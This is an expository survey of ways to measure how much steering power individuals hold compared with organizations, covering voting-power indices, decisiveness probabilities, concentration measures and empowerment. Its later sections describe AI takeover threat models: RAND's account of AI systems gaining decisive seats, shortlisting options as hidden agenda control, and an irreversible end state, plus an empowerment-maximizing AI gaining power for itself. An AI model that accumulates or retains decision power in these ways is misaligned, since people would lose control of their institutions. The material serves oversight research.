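# Measuring how much power over society individuals hold compared with organizations

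## What counts as power, and whose power it is

Researchers who study the distribution of power try to find out who can change what happens to a society. Some compare individuals with organizations by asking how many of the decisions that affect large numbers of people are made by individuals acting for themselves, as voters, owners, workers, consumers, litigants or donors, and how many are made by companies, state agencies, unions, parties and funds, which act under their own names and outlast their members. Political scientists, sociologists, economists and legal scholars have built partial measures of this division, from mathematical models of voting to counts of lawsuits, but none gives the whole division as a single number. Artificial intelligence (AI) is another reason to study it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that people could lose influence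 over the economy, state and culture step by step as AI replaces their participation.

Steering power is the ability to change which of several possible outcomes a society gets on matters that affect many people. A consequential decision is one that binds or materially affects many people other than the person who makes it.

### Resources, authority and influence

Statistics on power track resources, formal authority or influence. Resources are what an actor could use, such as money, staff or information. Formal authority is the right to decide, which comes from a constitution, a contract or a job title. Influence is the difference an actor makes to the result. When a US president deals with the Senate, patronage and popularity are resources, the veto is formal authority, and any change the president causes in the Senate's votes is influence. Steering power is influence, but most public records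 cover resources or authority, because wealth and job titles are documented and influence usually isn't.

In 1957 the political scientist Robert Dahl, in *The Concept of Power*, gave a definition of influence that later writers still start from. A has power over B to the extent that A can "get B to do something that B would not otherwise do". A bystander who "commands" drivers to keep to the right has no power over them, since they would keep to the right anyway. A policeman who turns them off their route does. Dahl put this into arithmetic. Let *p*₁ be the probability that B responds in a certain way if A acts, and *p*₂ the probability that B responds in that way if A does nothing. The amount of A's power is then

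*M* = *p*₁ − *p*₂

In Dahl's example, the Senate raises taxes with probability 0.4 if the president appeals to the nation on television and 0.1 if the president does not. The president's power over the Senate, *M*, is the difference between the two probabilities, 0.3. If the probabilities are equal, *M* is zero, however rich or highly placed the actor may be.

The order of events matters as well. The president of Dahl's imaginary XYZ Corporation announces new policies and the top officials comply at once, but the head of the sales department proposed every one of those policies first. Someone using only an organization chart would attribute the power to the president, while someone with a dated record of who proposed what would attribute it to the head of sales.

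Dahl's *M* can rank two actors only if they seek comparable responses from comparable people. Dahl could bring ten students to a Friday afternoon examination with near certainty, while the New Haven police could stop about half the drivers near his office from overstaying the parking limit. He thought it impossible to say which of them had more power, because no valid method combines the range of responses, the number of people and the change in probability into one scale. This is a serious restriction when comparing individuals with organizations, because shares of power can be calculated only in units that add up to a total. The claim that "individuals hold 30 percent of the power" has no meaning until someone specifies the class of decisions and the weight of each.

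### Power without open conflict

Dahl did fieldwork on open disputes in New Haven, Connecticut. He and his colleagues checked whether a supposed ruling elite regularly got its way on key issues and, as Lukes (2012) recounts, concluded that different groups prevailed on different issues. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz objected in 1962 that the powerful can also keep an issue from coming up. Suppose tenants want a limit on rents, but the chair of the city council never lists the proposal for debate. A researcher who counts votes would miss the chair's power because no vote takes place. The chair has agenda control, which is power over which options or information reach the people who decide.

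Steven Lukes, a social theorist, added shaping what people want to the forms of power. He cites Martha Nussbaum's account of women in India who depend heavily on men, have no chance to learn the skills open to men, and may regard their position as natural. When they do, there is no grievance to suppress and very little to observe. Lukes treats how to tell real agreement from agreement produced by power as an open problem. James Scott, drawing on studies of slavery, serfdom and untouchability, disputes that subordinate people who appear to accept their position really do. He argues that they constantly dissent in private and perform consent in public. Surveys cannot easily settle the matter, because people who hide their views for safety may also hide them from interviewers.

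The political scientist David Baldwin argues that this debate had little to do with Dahl's abstract concept of 1957. That seems right, because *M* applies to the council chair without any change. A researcher can compare the probability of a rent limit if the chair lists the proposal with the probability if the chair does not. The critics changed where a researcher has to look, which matters for AI because software that shortlists job applicants or ranks search results controls an agenda without casting a vote.

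### Organizations as rivals and as instruments

The sociologist James Coleman argued in *The Asymmetric Society* (1982) that relations between individuals and "corporate actors" had become steadily more unequal over the previous hundred years. His term covers governments, trade unions and associations as well as business corporations. His paper *Loss of Power* describes the mechanism. A person who holds a resource has a right to benefit from it and a right to direct its use. People who invest in a company or join an association give up the second right to increase the benefit, and so lose power. Coleman proposed ways to calculate that loss for a society. He did not see the exchange as purely harmful, because corporate actors had also given people freedoms that their ancestors never had.

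The opposing view is that individuals use organizations to gain power they would lack alone. Berk's *Corporate Power and Its Discontents* (2006) describes how American trade unionists made this case from the 1870s. They argued that industry had become so concentrated that no single worker could bargain effectively, and that only collective action could equalize labor and capital. By 1952 the economist John Kenneth Galbraith was writing of "countervailing powers" in government, interest groups and unions. Dan-Cohen's *In (Faint) Praise of the Large APs* (2006), where "APs" means "artificial persons", applies the idea to the courts, where unions, nonprofits and public agencies have many of the same advantages as corporations and can use them against corporations.

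The two views can fit the same facts. Suppose ten thousand workers form a union and win a raise that none could have won alone. Judged by results, the workers have gained, but by Dahl's measure each member has almost no power over what the union does, because one vote in ten thousand rarely changes anything. Coleman compares the member with the union, whereas the unionists compared a worker with a union to one without. A tally that counts every union victory as a win for organizations would therefore count the raise as a loss for people. Berk distrusts the division into natural and artificial persons for a related reason. The groups that fought corporations were legal creations too, and they formed themselves in relation to the corporations they opposed.

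### Three attribution rules

Organizations act through people, so any decision an organization makes could count as its own or as some person's. An attribution rule determines which, and one is needed even when only two people are involved. In Coleman's theory, according to Understanding Society's *Coleman on the elementary actor* (2012), a minimal corporate actor exists as soon as one person (the agent) acts for another (the principal).

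When a worker's pension fund owns shares in a company, a fund manager votes the shares, the shareholders elect a board, the board appoints a chief executive, and the chief executive may close a factory. The worker is in some sense a part owner but may never have heard of the factory. Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means described this gap between ownership and control in 1932. In their account, as Dissent's *The Corporation in America* summarizes it, stockholders are effectively passive and their only real power is to sell. A pension saver often lacks even that power, because the fund chooses what to sell. Tracing who receives the money does not help much either. Dan-Cohen points out that who finally benefits from a corporation's gains depends on how widely its shares are held, whom its institutional investors serve, and how much reaches employees and customers.

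Three rules are available:

- Under the legal-actor rule, a decision belongs to the body that takes it in law. The company closed the factory.
- Under the control rule, it belongs to the person who has the last word in practice, whether that is the chief executive or a large shareholder.
- Under the removal rule, it belongs to anyone whose replacement by another person would have changed the outcome.

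Counting the decisions on which a person has the last word can give a different result from counting the decisions that would change if someone else held the job. In an invented example, a company makes ten consequential decisions in a year. The chief executive has the last word on eight, and a fund manager's votes settle the other two. A different chief executive would have decided five of the eight differently, but competition would have forced any chief executive to make the same choice on the other three. A different fund manager would have changed three decisions: the two settled by vote, and one of those five, which the chief executive had scaled back to suit the fund.

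| Rule | Company | Chief executive | Fund manager | Worker | No one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal actor | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Control | 0 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Removal | 0 | 5 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

Human beings hold 0 percent of the decisions under the legal-actor rule, 100 percent under the control rule and 70 percent under the removal rule. The worker holds none under any rule. Adding rows together counts the same power twice. A researcher who adds the company's ten decisions to the ten that its chief executive and fund manager control would report twenty decisions when there were only ten. This mistake is easy to make when one source lists powerful companies and another lists powerful people. The removal row alone adds up to more than ten, because either of two people could have changed one of the decisions.

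No rule is correct for every purpose. In *Foundations of Social Theory*, Coleman accepts that an analysis of an economy may treat firms as units, while other questions require an account of the people who help to control them. For steering power, the removal rule is closest to Dahl's *M*, since both compare the result with and without a given actor. It also requires the most information, because the analyst must know what would have happened otherwise. The control rule also has difficulties. Mizruchi (2004) describes how sociologists reopened the argument over ownership and control of large corporations in the late 1960s, more than thirty years after Berle and Means.

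### AI as a fourth actor

*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) proposes treating some AI systems as actors in their own right, alongside People, the State and Enterprises. Its criterion is functional and involves no claim about consciousness. An entity is an actor if others must arrange their behavior around its operations, must treat its outputs as decisions that call for a response, and cannot easily bypass it. This includes a fraud-detection system whose output leads a bank to freeze an account, but excludes markets because they only aggregate what many separate participants do.

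Each of the four actors may hold five kinds of power: economic, epistemic (control of data and of what passes for fact), narrative (control of how people interpret facts), authoritative (commands that others accept as legitimate) and physical. This grid of actors and kinds of power is a useful checklist because it covers more than money and office, but it contains no quantities.

One objection is that the fraud system acts for the bank, which chose it and can replace it. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues concede part of this when they call AI's legitimacy "entirely derivative", meaning that it comes from the people and institutions that design, deploy and rely on it. In *People and Persons* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), the legal scholar Eric Orts doubts that AI systems should become legal persons. He argues that corporations, unlike AI, consist at least partly of living human beings, so liability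 should fall on those who produce and use the technology.

For measurement, there is a strong case for attributing an AI system's decisions to the organization that uses it. If a bank's AI freezes an account and the decision is counted as the AI's, the bank will look less powerful simply because it automated. It is safer to record who holds the decision and, separately, whether AI made, filtered or drafted it. An organization is an AI-mediated institution if AI does any of these for a substantial part of its decisions. The case for attributing decisions to the organization alone is weaker when staff can neither explain the system's outputs nor run the organization without it. The bank still made the decision in law, but everyone who works there may have been unable to change the result.

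The choice of attribution rule also determines whether a measure registers such a change. Suppose that clerks used to decide which accounts to freeze and a model now does so. Under the legal-actor rule the decisions are still the bank's, and under the control rule the same senior manager may still be in charge. Only the removal rule registers a difference, because a different clerk might have decided not to freeze a customer's account, and no clerk now makes that decision.

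### Four tests for a measure

Any candidate measure faces four tests: validity, coverage, a long time series and resistance to gaming.

A valid measure of power tracks influence itself, not something that merely accompanies it. Dahl, with James March and a third colleague, ranked 34 US senators by how much more likely the Senate was to pass a measure when the senator favored it than when the senator opposed it. They had to use recorded votes from 1946 to 1954 as a stand-in for earlier lobbying. Dahl recognized that a senator with no influence who always guessed the majority's position and voted with it would rank at the top. He called this the problem of the chameleon. Luck can also be mistaken for power. *Power and luck* (Lukes and Haglund, 2012) examines the proposal that some groups get what they want without trying, and that this is good fortune rather than power.

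Coverage is the range of decisions and participants that a measure includes. Dahl criticized a study of a large Southern city in which leaders chose ten people from a list of forty whom they would want to decide on an unspecified project. Their answers suggested that a small group sat at the top of a pyramid of power. But nobody asked them separately about taxes, schools and new industry, and they might have chosen different people for each.

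Coleman's thesis and the hypothesis of gradual disempowerment both concern change, so testing either requires a long time series. To isolate the effect of AI, the series has to begin before institutions adopted AI and keep the same definitions afterwards. This is difficult because, as Dahl noted, even treating two tax bills from different years as comparable depends on the researcher's judgment.

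A measure resists gaming if an organization cannot improve its score while its power stays the same. If a regulator counted every decision with a human signature as a human decision, a bank could employ one clerk to approve a model's output, and the human share of its decisions would be 100 percent.

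## Formal models: voting power, decisive coalitions and empowerment

Formal models of power use the rules of a decision to calculate how often each participant could change the result. Voting is the best-studied case, because a constitution or company charter states who may vote, how much each vote weighs, and how many votes a proposal needs. The calculations are easy to apply to almost any institution because they require no data on wealth, reputation or behavior, but most complaints about them are also about this omission.

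### Votes and power

Suppose three shareholders hold 50, 49 and 1 percent of a company's votes, and a resolution needs 51 percent to pass. A decisive coalition is a set of participants who can settle a decision whatever the others want. Here, the largest shareholder forms a decisive coalition with either of the others, and so do all three together. The two smaller shareholders cannot pass a resolution without the largest because together they hold only 50 percent. A participant is pivotal if changing their vote would change the result.

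The Banzhaf index, which the lawyer John Banzhaf published in 1965, counts the decisive coalitions that would fail if a given participant left, and divides that count by the total for all participants. When three shareholders hold 50, 49 and 1 percent of the votes and a decision needs more than half, a coalition is decisive if it includes the largest shareholder and at least one other. The largest shareholder is critical in all three such coalitions. The other two are each critical only in their pair with the largest. The counts are therefore 3, 1 and 1, and the indices are 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5.

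Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik proposed a different index in 1954. In their index, participants join the supporters of a proposal one at a time, and the pivotal participant is the one whose votes bring the total up to the quota. Three shareholders can join in six orders.

| Order of joining | Running total | Pivotal shareholder |
|---|---|---|
| 50, 49, 1 | 50, 99 | 49 |
| 50, 1, 49 | 50, 51 | 1 |
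| 49, 50, 1 | 49, 99 | 50 |
| 49, 1, 50 | 49, 50, 100 | 50 |
| 1, 50, 49 | 1, 51 | 50 |
| 1, 49, 50 | 1, 50, 100 | 50 |

The Shapley–Shubik indices are therefore 4/6, 1/6 and 1/6. On both indices, the holder of 49 percent of the votes has no more power than the holder of 1 percent. *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work* (Gelman, Katz and Bafumi, 2004) gives another example, in which four jurisdictions cast 12, 9, 6 and 2 votes and a simple majority wins. Any two of the three larger jurisdictions can win together, so the one with 12 votes has no more power than the one with 6, and the one with 2 can never change the result. An accurate table of shareholdings or seats can therefore be a poor guide to influence.

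Banzhaf's index measures a participant's influence over the result, whereas specialists usually read Shapley and Shubik's as the share of the spoils that a participant can expect from bargaining. Ruff and Pukelsheim (2009) explain in *A Stochastic Synopsis of Binary Voting Rules* that the indices also differ in how they treat votes. Banzhaf's approach treats all possible divisions of the voters as equally likely, while Shapley and Shubik's implies that votes are correlated. One way to reproduce the Shapley–Shubik figures is to draw a single level of support at random between 0 and 100 percent and let every participant vote yes with that probability. The choice of assumption makes little difference in a company with three shareholders but an enormous difference in an electorate of millions.

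### The chance that one vote decides

Take an election with two candidates in which *n* other people vote, where *n* is an even number, and each of them in effect tosses a fair coin. One more voter is pivotal only if the others split exactly in half. The chance of that is the number of ways to pick half of the voters, divided by the number of all possible results:

*P* = *n*! / [(*n*/2)!]² × 1/2ⁿ

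Stirling's approximation replaces *n*! with √(2π*n*) (*n*/*e*)ⁿ. Almost everything then cancels, which leaves

*P* ≈ √(2/π*n*)

With a million other voters, one voter's chance of deciding the outcome is about 1 in 1,250. This chance falls only with the square root of the number of voters, so an electorate a hundred times larger makes each voter a tenth as likely to decide.

If each voter supports one candidate with probability *p* instead of one half, the formula gains a second factor, [4*p*(1−*p*)] raised to the power *n*/2. At *p* = 0.5 this factor equals 1, so the result is unchanged. At *p* = 0.51 the bracket equals 0.9996, and with a million voters it is raised to the power 500,000, which makes the factor almost zero.

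| Other voters | Chance of deciding, support at 50% | Chance of deciding, support at 51% |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 40 | 1 in 48 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 125 | 1 in 930 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 400 | 1 in 190 billion |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,250 | about 10⁻⁹⁰ |

Nobody knows the true level of support before an election, so an estimate of the probability of a tie must account for that uncertainty. A forecaster who expects 51 percent support with a standard error of three points must allow a good chance that it is 50. The probability of a tie is then roughly the height of the forecast's probability curve at 50 percent, divided by the number of voters. For a million voters this is about 1 in 80,000, which is far below the coin-toss figure but far above the figures like 10⁻⁹⁰ that some people cite to argue that voting is pointless. Such figures come from treating 51 percent as a known fact. The statistician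 Andrew Gelman, in *A new argument for estimating the probability* (2024), attributes them partly to innumeracy.

The philosopher Toby Ord has found a lower limit that needs even less information, assuming only that the probability curve for the vote share has a single peak. If the peak lies on the favorite's side of 50 percent, the curve rises from a landslide for the underdog to the 50 percent mark, so its height there is at least its average height over the range where the underdog wins. That average is twice the underdog's chance of winning. The probability that one vote decides the election is therefore at least 2/*n* times that chance. If the underdog has a 10 percent chance among a million voters, the limit is 1 in 5 million. The limit guarantees little in a one-sided contest. Gelman expected 15 to 20 million Californians to vote in the 2024 presidential election and put the chance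 of a tie in the state at far less than 1 in 20 million.

In *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?*, Gelman, Silver and Edlin (2009) estimated the chance that a single vote would decide the 2008 US presidential election. Using state forecasts from a week before the election, they multiplied the chance that a state's electoral votes would be necessary for victory by the chance that the state's vote would be tied in that case. The result was 1 in 60 million for the average American voter and about 1 in 10 million for voters in New Mexico, Virginia, New Hampshire and Colorado.

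These estimates are among the few direct measurements of an individual's steering power, because the chance that one vote decides an election is Dahl's *M* applied to a ballot. However, they are not shares of a total. When one side wins by a single vote, every voter on the winning side is pivotal, so the probabilities for a whole electorate need not add up to 100 percent.

### What a bloc gains

The British geneticist Lionel Penrose, who had arrived at Banzhaf's index in 1946, saw that a small group can dominate a large electorate if its members vote together. Suppose a million people vote independently and are evenly split on average, and another 2,000 vote as a bloc. The margin among the million has a standard deviation of √*n*, or 1,000 votes. The bloc decides the result whenever that margin is smaller than 2,000 votes, or two standard deviations, in either direction. It therefore decides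 about 95 percent of elections with 0.2 percent of the votes.

Who holds this power depends on how the bloc decides its vote. If its members first take a majority vote among themselves, each has about a 1 in 59 chance of deciding the whole election, compared with 1 in 1,250 for a lone voter before the bloc existed. Each outsider's chance drops to about 1 in 9,300, because a single outside vote now matters only if the million outsiders lean against the bloc by almost exactly 2,000 votes. The average across all voters falls to about 1 in 7,000. If a leader dictates the bloc's vote instead, the leader has a 95 percent chance of deciding the election and the other 1,999 members have no chance.

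Gelman and Katz proved that when voters choose by coin toss, every system of coalitions gives the population a lower average chance of being decisive than a simple majority vote does, even though forming a coalition raises that chance for its members. In a related model, Gelman found that the best size of bloc for its own members is about 1.4 times the square root of the number of voters, or 1,400 in an electorate of a million. Voters therefore have reason both to form blocs and to break up blocs that have grown too large, which he suggests could make politics unstable even if nobody's preferences change.

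This partly reconciles Coleman's view of organizations with that of the trade unionists. Members of a democratic bloc have more influence than they would have alone, but blocs still lower the average person's influence.

The 95 percent figure depends heavily on the assumption that the million people vote independently. Suppose instead that their opinions move together, so that a forecaster expects an even split with a standard error of three percentage points. The standard deviation of the margin then rises from 1,000 votes to 60,000, and the same bloc decides fewer than 3 percent of ballots.

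### Rules against real alignments

The main objection to the Banzhaf index and its relatives is that they ignore what people want and whom they side with. They are called a priori indices because they are calculated from the voting rules alone. In the company with 50, 49 and 1 percent, alliances can change the shareholders' power even though the charter stays the same. Suppose the smallest shareholder is the daughter of the largest and always votes with him. Together they have 51 percent, and the power of the shareholder with 49 percent falls from 1/5 to zero. If she always votes with the holder of 49 percent instead, there are two blocs of 50 percent, neither can act without the other, and each has half the power.

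If voters in mass elections chose independently, as the coin-toss assumption holds, results would get closer as the number of voters, *n*, grew, with the percentage margin shrinking in proportion to *n* to the power −0.5. California had 38 times as many voters as Vermont in 2000, so its vote share would be only about a sixth as variable. Gelman, Katz and Bafumi examined the presidential vote in every state from 1960 to 2000 and found a best-fitting exponent of −0.16. They also found that margins depended only weakly on the number of voters in elections to US state legislatures, the House of Representatives and the Senate, and in national elections in Europe. The chance of casting a decisive vote thus falls almost in proportion to 1/*n*, much faster than the square-root formula implies.

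Gelman and colleagues showed why with a simulation. They shifted the presidential results so that every election was a national tie, then assigned the country's 435 congressional districts to states at random. This removed national and regional swings, and the exponent became −0.494, almost exactly the coin-toss value. Real voters react to the same recessions and scandals, so their votes move together. Because they treated votes as coin tosses, Banzhaf and others had concluded that the Electoral College, in which each state casts a fixed number of votes for president, greatly favors voters in large states. Estimates from election forecasts show that state size makes very little difference, with a slight advantage for the smallest states.

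Defenders reply that an a priori index is supposed to ignore alliances, because people who write a constitution or a charter must compare rules without knowing who will side with whom in the future. Coleman took this position in the 1960s, writing that an analysis of rules cannot predict behavior but is a useful input to predictions. Gelman and colleagues answer that not knowing future alliances does not require anyone to model votes as coin tosses. A model in which the general level of support is itself uncertain uses no more information about particular parties, and it yields the 1/*n* rule that fits the data.

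The defense is sound for comparing two draft charters, but it does not justify using the indices to describe who holds power in a particular year. The indices also do not reflect automation. If a fund lets an AI system cast its 49 percent of the votes, the fund's weight and the quota stay the same, and so do its Banzhaf and Shapley–Shubik indices.

### Power to initiate and power to prevent

A shareholder with 50 percent can block every resolution in the example but cannot pass one alone. The Banzhaf index combines these abilities into one number. Coleman (1968) measured them separately in *Control of Collectivities and the Power of a Collectivity to Act*, and his measures became standard after he republished them as a book chapter in 1971.

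He first defined the body's power to act as the fraction of all possible coalitions that are decisive. Three shareholders can form eight coalitions, counting the empty one, and three of these are decisive, so the company's power to act is 3/8. A member's power to prevent action is the fraction of decisive coalitions that would no longer be decisive without that member. A member's power to initiate action is the fraction of non-decisive coalitions that would become decisive if that member joined.

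| Shareholder | Power to prevent | Power to initiate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3/3 | 3/5 |
| 49% | 1/3 | 1/5 |
| 1% | 1/3 | 1/5 |

Coleman applied the scheme to the United Nations Security Council, whose five permanent members each have a veto. The original council had eleven members and needed seven votes to pass a resolution, and only 57 of its 2,048 possible coalitions (2.8 percent) could do so. The enlarged council has fifteen members and needs nine votes, and 848 of its 32,768 possible coalitions (2.6 percent) can pass a resolution. The council's ability to act was already low, and adding members reduced it slightly. For the United States, Coleman estimated that Congress's right to override a presidential veto contributes only about 6.6 percent of the country's total power to enact legislation.

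These results make it harder to treat power as a fixed sum divided between individuals and organizations. When a council cannot act, the power to initiate action that its members lose goes to whoever benefits from leaving things as they are, not to the public. Coleman gives the example of nuisances such as water pollution and false fire alarms, which are hard to stop because the community has less power to act. One person can cause such a nuisance, but many must agree before the community can restrain it.

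### How concentrated is power?

Once every participant has a share of power, a researcher can sum up the distribution in one number. The simplest is the top-*k* ratio, the combined share of the *k* largest holders:

*C*ₖ = *s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*ₖ

where *s*₁ is the largest share, *s*₂ the next largest, and so on. The Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI) uses every share:

HHI = *s*₁² + *s*₂² + … + *s*ₙ²

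The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) equals 1 when one actor holds everything and 1/*n* when *n* actors hold equal parts. Its inverse, 1/HHI, is the number of equal holders that would produce the same concentration.

The results of both formulas depend on what is being shared. In the three-shareholder company, the top-two ratio is 99 percent for votes but 80 percent for Banzhaf power. The choice of power index also matters. Abe (2026) points out in *Measuring Concentration of Power in Approval Voting Games* that a permanent member of the Security Council has about 100 times the power of a non-permanent one on the Shapley–Shubik index, 10 times on the Banzhaf index and 2.5 times on the Deegan–Packel index. The Deegan–Packel index considers only minimal winning coalitions, which would fail if any member left, and divides the credit for each equally among its members. The concentration formulas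 therefore give very different results for the same council depending on which of the three indices is used.

| Index | Permanent to non-permanent member | Share of the five permanent members | HHI | Equivalent number of equal members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley–Shubik | about 100 to 1 | 98% | 0.19 | 5.2 |
| Banzhaf | about 10 to 1 | 83% | 0.14 | 7.0 |
| Deegan–Packel | 2.5 to 1 | 56% | 0.08 | 12.3 |

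Abe warns that critics of a voting rule have an incentive to choose the index that makes power look concentrated, while its supporters have the opposite incentive. He therefore lists properties that a measure of concentration should have. For example, adding people who can never affect a decision should make no difference, and replacing a sole decision-maker with two who must agree should halve the score. Only the sum of squared Deegan–Packel shares, multiplied by a constant, satisfies these properties and two further conditions. This sum measures how much the minimal winning coalitions overlap, so power counts as concentrated when the same few members appear in all of them.

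Abe's conditions imply the formula, but one of them is open to dispute. It requires the same score for a body in which everyone must agree and a body in which anyone can act alone. Power is equally spread in both, but Coleman's measure of a body's ability to act is very low for the first and very high for the second.

*Power and Control in Complex Networks* (Abeltino, Bacaloni and colleagues, 2026) places pivotal-power indices and concentration measures in separate families because the indices describe single actors and the concentration measures describe a whole system. Neither family distinguishes a person from a company. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, for example, is 0.1 whether power is split equally among ten people or ten corporations. To compare individuals with organizations, a researcher must first label every holder as one or the other under a stated attribution rule, then compare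 the two groups' total power.

### Decisive coalitions with AI members

In April 2026 RAND, an American nonprofit research institute, published a model that labels participants as humans or AI systems rather than as individuals or organizations. *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026) draws on social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups turn their members' preferences into a joint decision. It describes a decision-making process by its decisive coalitions and tracks three properties over time: the distribution of decisive coalitions, the size of the minimal ones (those that can spare no member), and their composition (how many of their members are human).

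For example, on a hypothetical planning board of five people, any three can approve a building site. The board therefore has ten minimal decisive coalitions, one for each possible group of three.

Moon and Boudreaux identify three ways people can lose power. In one, which they call human disenfranchisement, fewer people take part. If a five-member board that decides by majority shrinks to three members, the number of minimal coalitions falls from ten to three and their size from three to two. In another, AI enfranchisement, AI systems gain decision-making power of their own. If AI systems take over seats on the five-member board one at a time, the number and size of the minimal coalitions stay the same, and only their composition changes.

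| Seats | People only | People and AI | AI only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 people | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 people, 1 AI | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 3 people, 2 AI | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 2 people, 3 AI | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| 1 person, 4 AI | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 AI | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The first AI seat removes six of the ten coalitions in which people can decide on their own, the second removes three, and the third removes the last one. Moon and Boudreaux also consider the rate of erosion, and want their metrics to detect when it speeds up.

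A list of coalitions can still understate the change. If copies of the same AI model hold two of the five seats and always vote alike, they form a bloc. When the other three members are people who vote independently, the bloc is pivotal in 75 percent of cases and each person in 25 percent, compared with 37.5 percent for each person on the all-human board. Penrose's effect therefore applies to identical software as well as to disciplined parties, so an auditor would need to know which systems share a model.

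The remaining route is agenda control by AI. Suppose the board stays entirely human, but software reduces twenty possible sites to three before the members see them. Ten coalitions of three people can still choose among the three sites, so a count based on votes shows no change. To detect the change, a researcher has to start from all twenty sites and ask which coalitions could secure each one. No group of board members can secure any of the seventeen sites that the software removed. Boudreaux, interviewed in RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), calls this the most subtle of the mechanisms, since people would not know about the options they never saw. It is also the hardest to measure for the same reason, because someone has to keep a record of the discarded options.

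In the model's end state, a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. Every decisive coalition must then include all members of this minimal coalition, so each of them can veto any choice. Social choice theorists call such a group an oligarchy, or a dictator if it has one member. Having only one minimal decisive coalition does not by itself mean that people have lost control. A committee that requires unanimity also has exactly one, the entire committee. The coalition's size and membership distinguish this harmless case from one in which a few AI systems decide everything.

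Moon and Boudreaux describe the end state as irreversible. Boudreaux's reasons are more empirical than mathematical: AI systems in control would have to choose to return power, people might have lost the skills to use it, and removing AI from many institutions at once would be costly and complex. These claims are plausible but need their own evidence, because an organization that kept trained staff and working manual procedures could pass through the same sequence of coalitions and still restore human control. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organizations test whether they could restore human decision-making, and that policymakers consider requiring a minimum human presence in decisive coalitions for areas such as military applications and critical infrastructure.

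Measuring power with this model requires identifying the decisive coalitions in real institutions, where influence rarely follows the written rules. Boudreaux suggests tracking how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many tasks a single system handles. RAND is developing "agency audits" along these lines. Override rates are ambiguous on their own because people may accept a recommendation after checking it or without reading it. Controlled experiments on AI advice can help distinguish the two.

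The human-or-AI label also does not fully separate individuals from organizations. Five executives who act for a company count as five humans, so if decisions moved from voters to company boards, the composition would still be fully human. A researcher could fix this with three labels: people who act for themselves, people who act for an organization, and AI systems.

### Empowerment

Voting models apply only where there is something like a vote. Empowerment, a measure from information theory, covers any situation in which actions have consequences. Alexander Klyubin and colleagues introduced it in 2005 as the channel capacity between an agent's actions and the states of the world that follow:

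*E* = max *I*(*A*; *S*′)

Here *A* is the action, *S*′ is the resulting state, and *I* is their mutual information, the number of bits that an observer of the state could learn about the action. The maximum is over all the ways the agent could choose its actions. Someone with four buttons that reliably produce four different results has log₂ 4 = 2 bits of empowerment. If all four buttons produce the same result, the person has none.

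Empowerment measures the number of reachable outcomes on a logarithmic scale, without distinguishing important outcomes from trivial ones. A shopper who can take home any one of 32,768 products has 15 bits of empowerment. A voter in a referendum with a million other voters has almost none, because the result hardly depends on any one vote. A researcher measuring steering power would have to count only outcomes that affect many people, which would eliminate most of the shopper's 15 bits.

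Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, criticize Klyubin's measure because it has no clear connection with people's ability to attain goals, and because it ignores human error. They propose an alternative. A goal is any set of states of the world that a person might want. For each possible goal *g*, they take the probability *C* that the person would attain it, given how people actually behave, with a discount for delay. A person's power in bits is then

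*I* = log₂ Σ *C*²

where the sum runs over all possible goals. Someone who can attain any of *k* goals with certainty has log₂ *k* bits, as in Klyubin's measure. Squaring the probabilities rewards reliability. Two certain goals give 1 bit, while four goals with a 50 percent chance each give 0 bits, although the probabilities add up to 2 in both cases. The measure needs no knowledge of what anyone wants at present, only of what people could bring about if they wanted it.

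To combine many people's power, Heitzig and Potham use

*P* = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ*I*)

where the sum now runs over people, and the parameter ξ sets how strongly inequality lowers the total. With ξ = 1, two people who have 2 bits each produce an aggregate of 1. If one has 4 bits and the other has 0, the aggregate is about −0.09, even though the bits still add up to 4. A higher ξ protects the weakest more. At ξ = 3, no gain to seven other people who have 1 bit each can make up for one person's fall from 1 bit to 0. The value of ξ is a moral choice, so two researchers with identical data could disagree about whether a society had become more empowered.

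This formula and the RAND model can lead to opposite conclusions about the same software. Heitzig and Potham assume that people make more mistakes with longer menus, so an AI system that maximizes their measure would limit the number of options. If a person is about one seventh as likely to pick any particular wrong option as the right one, the best menu has roughly six items. Moon and Boudreaux would class the same shortlisting as agenda control. Which conclusion is right depends on whether people would have wanted the discarded options, and neither formula can determine that from the length of the menu.

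The aggregate depends only on the power of individual humans, so a company's growth affects it only if some person's ability to attain goals changes. Heitzig and Potham mention that one could also define a group's power by the goals it can attain collectively, which would allow companies and people to be compared on the same scale. Because the scale is logarithmic, the effective number of goals a company with 20 bits can attain is about 1,000 times that of a person with 10 bits, rather than twice.

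Heitzig and Potham analyze only small, stylized situations, and exact calculation becomes impractical in large ones. The score also depends on a model of how the world responds to each action and on a list of possible goals, so errors in either carry over into the score. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that an AI system built to raise human power might gain even more power for itself, for example by making discoveries that only it can understand and use. People's measured power could then rise while their share of all power fell.

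## Ownership records: who owns capital and who votes it

A share in a company normally gives its owner a claim on part of the company's income and a vote on who runs it. These are Coleman's rights to benefit and to direct, and many investors hold one without the other. Power indices are calculated from a list of who holds which votes, and for companies that list comes from ownership records.

### Income and control in a chain of companies

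Suppose a family owns 51 percent of a holding company, which owns 51 percent of an investment company, which owns 51 percent of a steelmaker. Outside investors own the remaining 49 percent at each level. If the steelmaker pays $100 million in dividends and each company passes on everything it receives, the investment company gets $51 million, the holding company $26 million and the family $13.3 million. The family's claim on the steelmaker's income is

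0.51 × 0.51 × 0.51 ≈ 0.133

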